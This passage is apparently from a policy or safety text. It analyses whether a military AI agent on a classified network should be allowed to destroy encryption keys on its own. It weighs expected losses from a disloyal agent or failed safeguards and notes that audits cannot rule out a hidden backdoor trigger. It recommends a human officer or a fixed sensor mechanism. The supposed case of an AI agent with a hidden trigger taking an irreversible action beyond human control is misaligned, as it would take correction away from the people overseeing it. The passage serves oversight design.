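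A military command wants an agent on a classified network to destroy the encryption keys at a remote site if the agent concludes that an enemy is about to capture the site. The action is irreversible, and taking it by mistake would cut off the site when it most needed to communicate. Suppose such a mistake would cause a loss of $5 billion. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the agent is disloyal and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards fail, the expected loss is $0.5 million, which might look acceptable. If those chances are 1 percent and 50 percent, the expected loss is $25 million. The official has no evidence to show which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

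The official should not let the agent act alone. Monitoring after the event cannot restore the keys, and neither training records nor a clean audit can rule out a hidden trigger. Martin and Mercer advise "extreme caution" before anyone deploys a fully autonomous system, and that advice clearly applies here.

The agent could still watch the incoming reports and recommend destroying the keys. An officer should then decide, using evidence that the agent did not write, such as a radio call to the site or a camera feed. The delay could let an enemy capture the keys. If the command cannot accept that risk, it could install a fixed mechanism, with no language model, that destroys the keys when two separate physical sensors detect a break-in. This mechanism could also fail, but engineers can test it against a short list of conditions.
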